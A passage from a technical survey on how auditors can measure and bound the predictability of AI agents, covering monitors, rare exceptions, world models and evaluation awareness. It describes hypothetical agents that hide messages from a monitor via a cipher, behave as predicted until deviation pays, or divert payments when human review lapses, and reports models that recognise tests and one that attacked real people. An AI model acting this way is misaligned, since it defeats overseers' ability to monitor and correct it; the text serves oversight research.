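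These estimates depend on one type of neural network and on how well the researchers tuned it. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to leave the ranking of datasets unchanged when the differences between them are large.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The later study by Qiu and colleagues supports the distinction between structure and noise. They trained models on four datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random strings and trivially repeating strings contained little learnable structure, images contained much more, and text contained the most. The plain prequential code gave similar figures for random strings, images and text, because it also counts the noise. A weakness of requential coding is that its total can only grow during training, so it still includes the bits for anything the student learns and later forgets.

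A short description of a forecaster is also useful as a guarantee. Qiu and colleagues use a standard theorem that applies when L bits describe a forecaster and it has trained on n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases from the same distribution exceeds its error rate in training by at most

√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a forecaster of 10,000 bits and a million cases, the difference is at most about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the forecaster's network has a billion weights.

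*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) reports the most critical result. It studies an approximation to epiplexity that takes little enough compute to use as a training objective, and applies it to networks that represent images. One version of the training let an observer reduce its error in predicting the representations of new images by 84%, compared with 19% for another version. Yet the more predictable representations were worse for recognising what the images showed, with 3.3% accuracy against 7.0%. Changing what the observer saw, from whole images to partly masked ones, mattered more than making the observer more elaborate. All these accuracies are low, and the score only approximates epiplexity, but the results are a good reason not to treat a score for structure as a measure of how well an observer can predict something.

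*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) raises a different limitation. It describes epiplexity as a measure of the structure available to an observer, and argues that a separate theory is needed to account for the resources an observer uses to acquire that structure in a finite time.

### A procedure for auditors

Auditors can apply these ideas without estimating epiplexity. They need a class of monitors (forecasters that an overseer could run in practice) and enough traces to train and test them.

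1. Decide what the monitor sees, what it must predict, how much time it has for each forecast, and how much computation is available for training.
2. Set aside some complete runs, preferably the most recent ones, for the final test.
3. Train several kinds of monitor within the budget on the other runs, and use part of those runs to choose the best.
4. Measure the chosen monitor's average surprise on the test runs, in bits per action. Do the same for a forecaster that receives no side information. The difference estimates the V-information.
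5. Repeat with larger computing budgets, but with the same traces and the same side information, and plot the loss against the budget.

The table shows the eventual loss, in bits per decision, of four increasingly powerful monitors for five simple agents. Every monitor receives the same log. The weakest uses only the overall share of approvals. The next also uses the last action. The third also tracks whether the number of approvals since the last escalation is odd or even. The strongest also has the keyed agents' generator and tries every possible 40-bit key.

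| Agent | Share of approvals | Last action | Odd or even | Key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Keyed agent, 40-bit key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keyed agent, 128-bit key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A falling curve shows that some of what the weaker monitors failed to predict was regularity, not noise. For the even process, this was about a quarter of a bit per decision. Apart from sampling error, the lowest loss on the curve is an upper limit on the agent's true uncertainty given the same side information. The limit holds even if a better monitor exists, because one monitor has already achieved that loss.

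A flat curve is much harder to interpret. The agent may be acting at random, or its actions may depend on something the monitor can't see. The training method may be unable to find a pattern the monitor could represent, or there may be too few traces to learn it from. Detecting the pattern may also take more computation than the largest budget allowed. The bottom three rows of the table are identical until the last column, and the lowest two never differ. Someone who stopped after three monitors would have had no reason to expect the drop for the agent with the 40-bit key. A flat curve therefore never proves that an agent is unpredictable, because every point on it is only an upper limit. Proving unpredictability would take a lower limit that holds for all monitors, including untried ones.

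An auditor who can rerun the agent can get such a limit for the uncertainty that comes from fresh randomness. Suppose the auditor repeatedly restores the same history, lets the agent act with fresh random numbers, and finds that two runs choose the same action with an average probability of a. Any observer who doesn't know the random numbers then has at least log₂(1/a) bits of uncertainty per action. Two runs of the coin agent match half the time, so no monitor can get below 1 bit. The keyed agent repeats itself exactly when it restarts from the same point, so its limit is 0. If its monitors can't get below 1 bit, the auditor knows that the remaining uncertainty doesn't come from fresh randomness.

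The same comparison can measure how much extra access helps an observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses a conditional form of V-information, which measures how much a new input lowers the loss of an observer who already has another. If the best monitor in a class has a loss of 0.50 bits per action with action logs alone and 0.35 bits when it also sees the agent's written reasoning, the reasoning gives that class of monitors 0.15 bits of additional usable information per action.

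### Is the choice of observer arbitrary?

One objection to these measures is that an auditor can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable observer. The choice can reverse a ranking. In the table, the even process is more predictable than the agent with the 40-bit key for a monitor that looks up the last action, but less predictable for the key-searching monitor. Almudévar and Ortega describe a similar effect in neural networks, where two internal representations can look different to an observer with a rigid set of forecasters but identical to one with a more flexible set.

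An auditor's own resources largely determine the choice of observer. Suppose a company has three months of logs and one graphics processor, and must decide within a second whether to block each payment. These limits determine what data its monitors have, how long they can run and how much they can learn. A forecaster that needs a day per payment is irrelevant to this company, even if perfectly accurate. A predictability measure defined relative to those monitors describes the agent and its overseer together, which is what the company needs to know.

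A resource budget doesn't determine which monitor to use, since many kinds can fit within it. This choice leaves limited room for manipulation, because every monitor within the budget gives a valid upper limit on the uncertainty in the agent's behavior, and the auditor can try several and report the lowest. A careless choice makes the agent look less predictable than it is, and anyone who suspects this can look for a better monitor. Comparisons between companies are harder, because a poorly equipped auditor will measure more uncertainty in the same agent. Such comparisons need a common reference class of monitors as well as each auditor's own.

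The reply fails when someone else's ability to predict the agent matters. A fraudster with more computing power than the auditor might work out which false claims the expense agent will approve. The auditor should then choose monitors that match the fraudster's probable resources, which are much harder to know.

It also fails when the agent has more computing power than its monitor. The search agent might examine millions of positions before each move. A monitor with a thousandth of its computing time can't run a copy of it fast enough and has to rely on learned patterns, such as common openings and tactics. Finzi and colleagues make a similar contrast between AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose networks have tens of millions of parameters, and the short program that would play perfect chess if it had enough time. The agent's moves do surprise the weak monitor, but an auditor who took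 this as a sign of erratic behaviour would be wrong, because the agent pursues its goal consistently.

An agent with more computation than its monitor could also exploit the difference. It could use a cipher to make some of its choices look random to the monitor, while another system with the key reads them as a message. If it can recompute the monitor's forecasts, it could behave as the monitor predicts until it would benefit from deviating. The monitor would then have low loss on past traces, and more training on them wouldn't help it predict the deviation, because they contain no example of it.

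## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

An amateur watching the search agent play another amateur can't predict its next move, but can be almost certain it will win. The measures so far mostly score forecasts of the next action, but an auditor may only need to predict the result.

### Why the moves are hard to forecast

An amateur can't always predict the search agent's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the agent. Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence uses the same reasoning. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names this argument after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's story about a superhumanly intelligent character, saying nobody could write it.

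The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In noughts and crosses, an adult can already know the best moves, so no program can outplay them. The principle applies to chess because chess remains unsolved and engines overtook people decades ago, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) notes. The principle also assumes that the observer can't run a copy of the program.

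The principle rules out only perfect forecasts. For example, *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) uses a small neural network that predicted the exact move in 21.3% of positions from ordinary players' online games and included it in its top five guesses in 54.8%. The network was not designed for accuracy, and engine moves may be harder or easier to predict than human ones. The converse of the principle is false, because when several moves are equally good, an observer who plays as well as the agent may still not know which one it will choose.

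### Why the result is easy to forecast

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict particular moves, but it does lead him to predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

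In his other example, he doesn't know the city, and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to reach the airport. That prediction depends on three premises.

1. The observer knows the agent's goal.
2. The agent plans well enough to achieve it.
3. The agent knows enough about its surroundings to carry out the plan.

The passenger doesn't need a map, or even to know the starting point. But the premise about planning needs evidence, usually a track record. If the search agent has won all 300 games it played against similar opponents, an auditor can be about 95% confident that it wins at least 99% of such games. The forecast also assumes that nothing outside the agent's control intervenes, such as a burst tyre.

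The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title as a term for becoming less sure of an agent's actions, but surer of their result, as the agent gets more capable. Its example compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

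The observer should also interpret surprising moves from the two players differently. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably better than the observer realised, because Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably bad. Auditors could use a similar distinction when their monitor predicts an agent's actions poorly. If runs with many surprising actions succeed at least as often as the others, the agent may be more capable than the monitor. If they fail more often, erratic behaviour is a likelier explanation.

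Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing special in predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball will go. But the observer's probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves aren't enough to work out that he will win.

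A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on. That comparison seems right to me­—

at least as far as the outcome is concerned. An agent doesn't have to be intelligent for its results to be predictable, as long as it keeps correcting its course towards a target. The actions are hard to forecast for different reasons, though. Anyone who can see the thermometer can forecast the thermostat's next action, whereas an amateur who sees the whole chessboard still can't forecast the search agent's.

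### Coarser descriptions

Predictability depends on which description of the behaviour the observer tries to forecast. Let X be a full description, such as a complete list of moves, and let g(X) be a coarser one that merges some possibilities, such as the result. Then

H(X) = H(g(X)) + H(X | g(X)).

The last term can't be negative, so merging possibilities never raises the entropy of a single variable. For example, a choice among eight equally likely moves has 3 bits of entropy. If exactly one of those moves is a capture, the entropy of whether the agent will capture is only 0.54 bits.

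Suppose the search agent makes 40 moves in a game, and at each turn an amateur narrows the choice to eight moves that seem equally likely. If the actual move is always among the eight, each move carries 3 bits of surprise for the amateur, and all 40 carry 120 bits. If the agent wins 99% of such games, the outcome carries 0.08 bits.

The amateur can't get that second forecast by adding up the first forecast's probabilities for all the games that end in a win. That sum would be the chance that RandomBlue wins, which might be 1%.

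| What the amateur forecasts | Average surprise |
|---|---|
| All 40 moves | 120 bits |
| The result, by adding up the move forecasts | 6.6 bits |
| The result, from the agent's goal and record | 0.08 bits |

Merging reduced the surprise, as it always must, but the resulting forecast is terrible. The good forecast comes from a separate model of the agent's goal and competence, which leaves out the moves. The two models contradict each other, and an observer with unlimited computing time would notice this and correct the move forecasts. The amateur can't, because doing so requires adding up the probabilities of too many games.

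An auditor who merges actions into broader labels should be careful about merging past actions as well as future ones. Suppose a coding agent endlessly repeats the cycle search, read, edit, test. The last action determines the next one, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. If the auditor merges search with read and edit with test, the last label leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next label. It is usually better to merge only what the monitor has to forecast and give it the full history of past actions.

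A coarse forecast can also be accurate because it is uninformative, like the forecast that the search agent will make a legal move. One way to check is to ask how often an agent without the goal would produce the same outcome. If RandomBlue wins 1% of the time and the search agent wins 99%, forecasting a win is informative about the search agent.

### Goals and beliefs as a compressed description

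In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) explains why describing a system by its goals and beliefs works so well. He starts with pictures of 900 dots that show five black bars, partly obscured by random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the picture can be described by a short rule for the bars plus about 70 bits to list the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, even with an efficient code. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

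Observers often don't need to predict the exceptions to a pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple pattern and accepting many errors, the other using a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can get rich, and the one with the simple pattern may do better by placing more bets in the same time.

His main example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. The computer might fill about 10¹³ cells. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, over hundreds of thousands of steps for each chess move. An observer who treats the pattern as a chess player can instead predict its move by looking for a good one. This takes far less work, but the prediction can be wrong because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

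Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. He estimates that in chess it usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. With 40 equally likely moves, that would leave four and reduce the uncertainty from 5.3 bits to 2. The intentional stance therefore helps somewhat in predicting the search agent's moves and much more in predicting its results.

### Predictable and legible motion

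So far the observer has known the goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would have expected that path, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the start of the path.

Both formulas assume that observers expect efficient motion. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, then

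predictability = exp(−C(path)),

so the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. Legibility is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G, averaged over the motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning because an early correct guess is more useful. The probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(V(S) − V(Q)), where V(S) is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start and V(Q) is the lowest cost from the current position. A goal therefore becomes more likely as the robot gets closer to it.

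Suppose a robot's hand starts 5 units from each of two cups and is reaching for the one on the right. On the straight path, it soon gets 2 units closer to the right cup and 1.5 units closer to the left. An observer who first thought both cups equally likely now gives the right cup a probability of 62%. If the hand swings out to the right instead, it might get 2 units closer to the right cup but only 0.5 closer to the left, which raises the probability to 82%. The detour makes the whole path about 0.7 units longer and half as predictable.

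Dragan and colleagues tested this conflict with videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. They chose pairs of paths that the two formulas ranked in opposite orders. To measure predictability, they asked viewers to imagine the path to a known goal and then rate how well the video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. The results supported the prediction that a more legible path can be less predictable.

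*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that exaggerating a motion increased its legibility only while the path stayed within a limit on how surprising it could be. Beyond that limit, viewers found the motion confusing and became less confident about the goal.

An overseer who assigned the task should usually prefer predictable behaviour, because departures from the expected path are then easier to notice. Legibility matters more when the overseer doesn't know what the agent is trying to do and might need to stop it early.

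### When an outcome forecast is enough

Forecasting the outcome is enough if the overseer would accept every run that leads to it. Chess meets this condition because the rules limit what the program can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent that can run code and send emails has no such limits unless someone builds them.

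**Side effects** are a problem because a coarse outcome groups harmless runs with harmful ones. Suppose a purchasing agent completes 99% of its orders but deletes some old records in 5% of the successful runs. The overseer has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will complete an order. After learning that it succeeded, the overseer still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether it deleted records. The overseer can redefine success as a completed order with no deleted records, but this finer outcome is harder to forecast.

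**Forbidden means** can become more likely as success becomes more certain. If the permitted methods can complete at most 70% of orders and the agent completes 99%, it must be using forbidden methods for at least 29% of orders. A suspiciously high success rate is therefore a reason to read the traces. Overseers can also block particular actions, as the €10,000 filter did for the expense agent, without predicting which of the remaining actions the agent will choose.

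**Wrongly assumed goals** undermine the forecast, and the agent's competence then makes matters worse. If the driver wants to go somewhere else, his skill and knowledge of the city make the passenger more likely to miss the flight. His first few turns may be the same as if he were driving to the airport.

Dennett argues that two observers can attribute different goals and beliefs to the same person, both predict well for a long time, and still disagree about a crucial case. One auditor might think that an agent handling expense claims is trying to pay valid claims, and another that it is trying to avoid complaints. Both would expect it to approve an ordinary valid claim, but they would disagree about an invalid claim from someone who complains a lot. If only one claim in 500 is like that, a log of 1,000 claims will contain about two. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot,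 Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal how harmful the agent believes its decisions to be, so an overseer can't learn this from the log.

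## Regular behaviour that changes outside the observed conditions

An observer of the exception agent can forecast "approve" every time and be right in 99.9999% of cases. This forecast is easy to learn and takes almost no time to compute, so the argument from a low entropy rate to easy prediction seems to hold here, provided that the agent's future follows the same distribution as its past. A long log of approvals is surprisingly weak evidence that it does.

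### How many clean cases an auditor needs

To an observer who doesn't see the contents of the cases, an escalation carries 19.9 bits of surprise (log₂ 1,000,000). But escalations are so rare that the agent's entropy is only about 0.00002 bits per case, and a log with no escalations compresses to almost nothing.

Suppose an auditor has n independent cases, all of them approvals, and wants to know how common escalations could still be. If the true rate is p, the probability of a log this clean is

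(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

If an agent escalates at rate p, the chance of seeing no escalations in n independent cases falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. An auditor who sees n clean cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. To bound the rate at one in a million, the auditor needs about three million clean cases, or about 4.7 million cases if one of them contains an escalation.

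Even that bound may not be reassuring. A company that handles ten million claims a year could still expect up to ten exceptions annually. If a single exception would be a disaster, the auditor might want a bound of one in a billion, which requires three billion clean cases.

The cases also have to be independent. Three million claims might come from 3,000 firms that each file the same claim a thousand times. They could then provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent cases, which bound the rate at only one in a thousand.

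The bound holds only for the mix of cases in the log. Suppose the agent escalates claims whose reference numbers end in six specific digits, and the company starts ending each number with a department code. If the code of a department that files 2% of claims matches those digits, the exception rate rises from one in a million to one in 50, although the agent still follows the same rule. Someone who knew the condition could trigger it every time.

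If the mix of cases changes but no kind of case becomes more than w times as common as before, the exception rate can't rise by more than a factor of w. An auditor who is sure that no kind of case has become more than twice as common can replace a bound of one in a million with one in 500,000. But for a kind of case that never arrived before, w is infinite, and the old log gives no bound.

An auditor who can create test cases may not need to wait for them to occur. If only the last six digits matter, a million tests cover every possible ending and settle the question. But the auditor first has to suspect that the digits matter. If the condition also depended on the day of the year, covering every combination would take 366 million tests.

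### Averages and worst cases

Entropy is the average surprise of events, weighted by their probability. As an event's probability falls, its weight falls in proportion but its surprise grows only logarithmically, so its contribution to the entropy shrinks towards zero. A one-in-a-thousand action contributes 0.01 bits per case, and a one-in-a-billion action contributes 0.00000003. Entropy also does not depend on an action's consequences, so it would be the same if the rare action were a payment of €10 million to a stranger.

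Some other quantities don't shrink this way. The table compares the exception agent with the coin agent and an agent that approves everything.

| Quantity | Always approves | Exception agent | Coin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Min-entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Largest possible surprise (bits) | 0 | 19.9 | 1 |
| Number of possible actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest probability of escalating any one case | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

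Min-entropy is a worst-case measure for someone protecting a password, but not for an auditor looking for rare exceptions. It depends only on the probability of the most likely action, so it is even less sensitive to those exceptions than Shannon entropy is.

The last row is the most useful for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action. It covers each possible case separately, so it stays valid when some cases become more or less frequent. Its value is hard to find because a clean log of any length is consistent with both an agent that always approves and one with an exception that hasn't come up yet. The auditor needs a proof, a filter that blocks the action, or a search that reaches the exceptional case.

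### What a record implies about new conditions

The exception agent's rule is arbitrary, so its past behaviour does not show what it will do when the condition arises. An agent with a goal might be easier to predict in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues work out how much easier, for an agent that picks the decision with the highest expected utility under its own model of the world. The auditor sees the situations, decisions and outcomes, including the utility, but not the model.

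Their central assumption is that the agent is "grounded", meaning that for every decision it could take, its model gives the same probabilities of what follows as the training environment does. This might be reasonable for an agent that learned in that environment by trial and error. The auditor must also be able to work out from the record what follows each decision. This is possible if the agent explored its options, but if it always approved, the record contains no escalations to learn from.

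Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, no matter which of the possible models the agent has. The agent is strongly predictable if the auditor can rule out all decisions but one. When the agent has only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their first theorem covers an intervention that fixes some feature Z of the environment at a value z. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent takes decision d in every case of the original environment, and let

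- p(d) be the share of cases in which the agent sees context c and Z has the value z
- m(d) be the average utility in those cases
- q(d) be the share of cases in which Z has some other value.

After the intervention, the utility that the agent expects from d in context c lies between

lowest(d) = m(d)p(d) / (p(d) + q(d)) and

highest(d) = (m(d)p(d) + q(d)) / (p(d) + q(d)).

The record doesn't show how the cases in q(d) would have turned out if Z had been z. The lower limit assumes that they would all have had context c and a utility of 0, and the upper limit assumes a utility of 1. The auditor can rule out a decision d* if and only if

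lowest(d) > highest(d*) for some other decision d.

If no decision meets this condition, then for any two decisions, some agents that fit the whole record disagree about which is better. When q(d) is small, the limits are close together, so an agent is more predictable in conditions that were common in the record.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and an outcome of 1 is good. The company wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at level 1. The table shows the outcomes in the original environment, then with the second drug according to two different world models.

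| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Original, A | Original, B | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Model 2, A | Model 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the original environment perfectly, and B is the better treatment there. With the second drug, an AI that has the first model still chooses B, and an AI that has the second model switches to A. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in the record, so an auditor couldn't learn which model the AI has from records of the original environment, however many they collected.

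The theorem gives the same answer. If the AI sees nothing else about the patient, it could expect a success rate anywhere from 20% to 80% from A with the second drug, and anywhere from 40% to 100% from B. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had blood pressure at level 1, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would not overlap, and the auditor would know that the AI would choose B.

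### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues calculate how the limits change in the medical example when the auditor assumes less. The figures below are lower limits on how much higher the AI might rate one treatment than the other. A positive figure would rule out the other treatment.

| What the auditor assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
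| The AI's model matches the original environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The match may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is usually good when the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90% of new patients are at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, "usually" means at least 90% of the time. Without such a link between the proxy and the recorded outcome, both figures drop to −1, the lowest possible value, and the record is useless for this purpose. If the agent only roughly maximises utility, the auditor must require a clear margin between two decisions rather than any positive difference.

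The bottom row is an instance of a general theorem. If the auditor and the agent know that part of the environment will change but not how, no record can rule out any decision. Auditors are often in this position because companies move agents to new markets or customers without knowing exactly what will be different.

Records from several environments narrow the limits again, particularly if someone deliberately varied the relevant feature in one of them. Knowing which variables influence which also helps. A longer log from the original environment wouldn't provide either kind of information.

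### Different policies with the same trace

A complicated plan can produce simple behaviour. Suppose one expense agent follows the rule "approve every claim". Another works out each time whether a human still reviews its payments. If so, it approves the claim. Otherwise, it pays the money into its own account. As long as humans review every payment, the two agents produce identical traces.

No measure that an auditor computes from the trace can separate them, because identical inputs give identical results. This applies to entropy estimates, compressed length, Kolmogorov complexity and the loss of every monitor. It also applies however much computing time the auditor has. Unlimited time would reveal the keyed agent's key, but it wouldn't help here, since the trace doesn't contain the missing information. (If the log also recorded how long each decision took, the second agent's extra calculations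 might show up, but the traces would then no longer be identical.)

A low complexity score is particularly easy to misread because it measures only the agent's behaviour so far, not the policy that produced it. A very short program can print a million approvals, but the policy behind those approvals could be of any length and involve any amount of planning.

Solomonoff's forecaster favours the simpler explanation. If the second agent's program is 200 bits longer than the first's, it starts with 2⁻²⁰⁰ times the weight. The ratio is the same after a million approvals, because both programs predicted every one of them. The forecaster's confidence in the simpler explanation therefore comes entirely from its initial preference for short programs. We can't tell from a clean log whether the training of real agents has a similar preference.

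### Access that could separate them

The most direct approach is to change the condition and run the agent again. An auditor who switches off human review in a test copy would immediately see the two expense agents behave differently, if the second one treats the change as real. The auditor also has to think of the right condition to change. Cryptographic results show that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that no feasible amount of testing would find.

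If the agent accepts goals from its users, an auditor can also vary the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover an approximate model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. Each query gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, such as getting a certain result at most 30 times in 100 attempts or getting it more than 30 times. The agent's first action shows which it is more likely to achieve, and repeating the query with thresholds other than 30 narrows the estimate of the result's probability.

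Their proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with fixed probabilities and no dead ends. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n successive steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.08 for an event of probability one half. For a one-in-a-million event it is at most 0.00016, but that is 160 times the event's probability, so the recovered model could leave the event out. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited skill or a limited horizon may never have needed to learn such rare transitions. They also prove that we can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate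 result of its next action.

This helps when the auditor knows the agent's goal but not its world model, as with the medical AI. It helps less with the second expense agent, which might pursue every goal the auditor sets during the test and still have a different goal of its own.

An auditor with the agent's source code could find the line that checks for human review. A language model has no such line, so the auditor would need to use tools that interpret the model's internal activity or rely on its written reasoning, which can help if it includes the real reasons for a decision.

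### Agents that notice tests

For an agent that can recognise tests, being tested may be a condition that holds in every case an auditor sees before release but in few cases afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

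According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such remarks used to be much rarer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

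Suppose an auditor sees no misconduct in 1,000 independent runs. The rule of three would normally bound the misconduct rate at about 0.3%. But if the agent writes in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test, a cautious auditor might count only the other 40 as evidence about ordinary use, which raises the bound to about 7%. Even that bound may be too low, since an agent can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

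An agent may consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it without acting on that belief. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. Anthropic looked for awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that it seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

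In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome.

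A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replicated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its stated beliefs did not reliably predict its actions. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is in one.

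XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models realised they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, much as both world models fit the medical AI's record, but they lead to different forecasts of how the models will behave in use.

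A high rate of test awareness therefore makes good conduct in tests weaker evidence than it looks, but doesn't show that an agent behaves worse in use. How much weaker depends on whether the agent can tell tests from real work, which the 96% figure doesn't measure. If an agent also suspected a test in 96% of real cases, it would have much the same beliefs in both settings, and its test results might predict its behaviour in use quite well.

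Auditors can try to make tests harder to distinguish from deployment. AISI has built a tool for this that simulates realistic deployment environments. Auditors can also measure the effect of signs of a test by running the same task with and without them, as peralice did. Logs from actual use avoid the problem of artificial tests, although an agent may still behave differently when it thinks someone will read them. These logs are available only once the agent is handling real cases, and a bound of one in a million still requires three million cases.

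## What measurements of current AI agents show

Tests of real agents use far fewer than three million cases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models through 191 tasks five times each, or 955 runs per model. GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, supplied 165 of the tasks. The other 26 came from τ-bench, where the agent handles an airline's customer service and can change bookings in a simulated database. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026.

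### Repeated runs of the same task

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent that succeeds at a task once would succeed again. If p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

With five runs, an agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. For five runs, an agent with a score of C gets the same result on two runs of the same task (3 + 5C)/8 of the time. This is 72% for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent.

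This measure only partly shows whether an agent would act the same on a second run. It compares only success and failure, so an agent that books a different wrong flight every time counts as perfectly consistent. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, just as short logs make entropy estimates too low. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

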